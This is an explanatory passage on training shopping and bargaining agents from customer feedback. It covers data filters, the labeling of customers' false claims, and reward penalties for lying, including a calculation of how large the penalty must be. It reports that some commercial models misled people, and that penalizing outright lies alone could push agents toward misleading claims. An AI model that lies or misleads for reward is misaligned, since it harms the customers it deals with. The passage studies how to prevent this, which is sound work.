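Hu and colleagues recommend strict filtering of training data but did not test it. Kongsilp tested a filter, but it was for unreliable praise rather than lies. An early version misclassified polite remarks about failures as approval, and three of the five models that learned from it collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this version, four of five models performed about as well for two weeks as models that learned from the true outcomes, but their performance had declined by day 60, apparently because so few lessons passed the filter.

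That filter would miss the mattress buyer's lie, because it selects for customers who are clearly and sincerely pleased, and a customer who has lied and received a discount is both. The shop would have to check the claim, for example by looking up what the rival was charging that day, and label it as confirmed, false or unknown. Treating unknown claims as false would penalize customers who had seen a price in a shop without a website.

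Whether to keep customers' false claims in the training data depends on what the model is for. A developer could delete them from the records used to teach a shopping agent how customers write. A shop's bot may need to be trained on them, clearly labeled, because it would otherwise be easy to fool. The labels would also let the developer ignore praise that a customer gave after a successful lie.

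Filtering records cannot prevent deception that comes from the reward, but developers can change the reward. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite work by Liao and others (2022), who trained a bargaining bot with a falsehood detector and a reward term that discouraged lying. The penalty must be large enough to make lying unprofitable. If a lie raises an agent's share of the gains from 0.5 to 0.7 and the detector catches 80 percent of lies, the agent gains 0.2 and loses on average 0.8 times the penalty, so the penalty must be above 0.25.

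A detector of false statements would miss much of the deception, because the untrained commercial models mostly misled without plainly lying. A penalty for only outright lies would leave misleading claims as profitable as before, and training could push an agent toward them.
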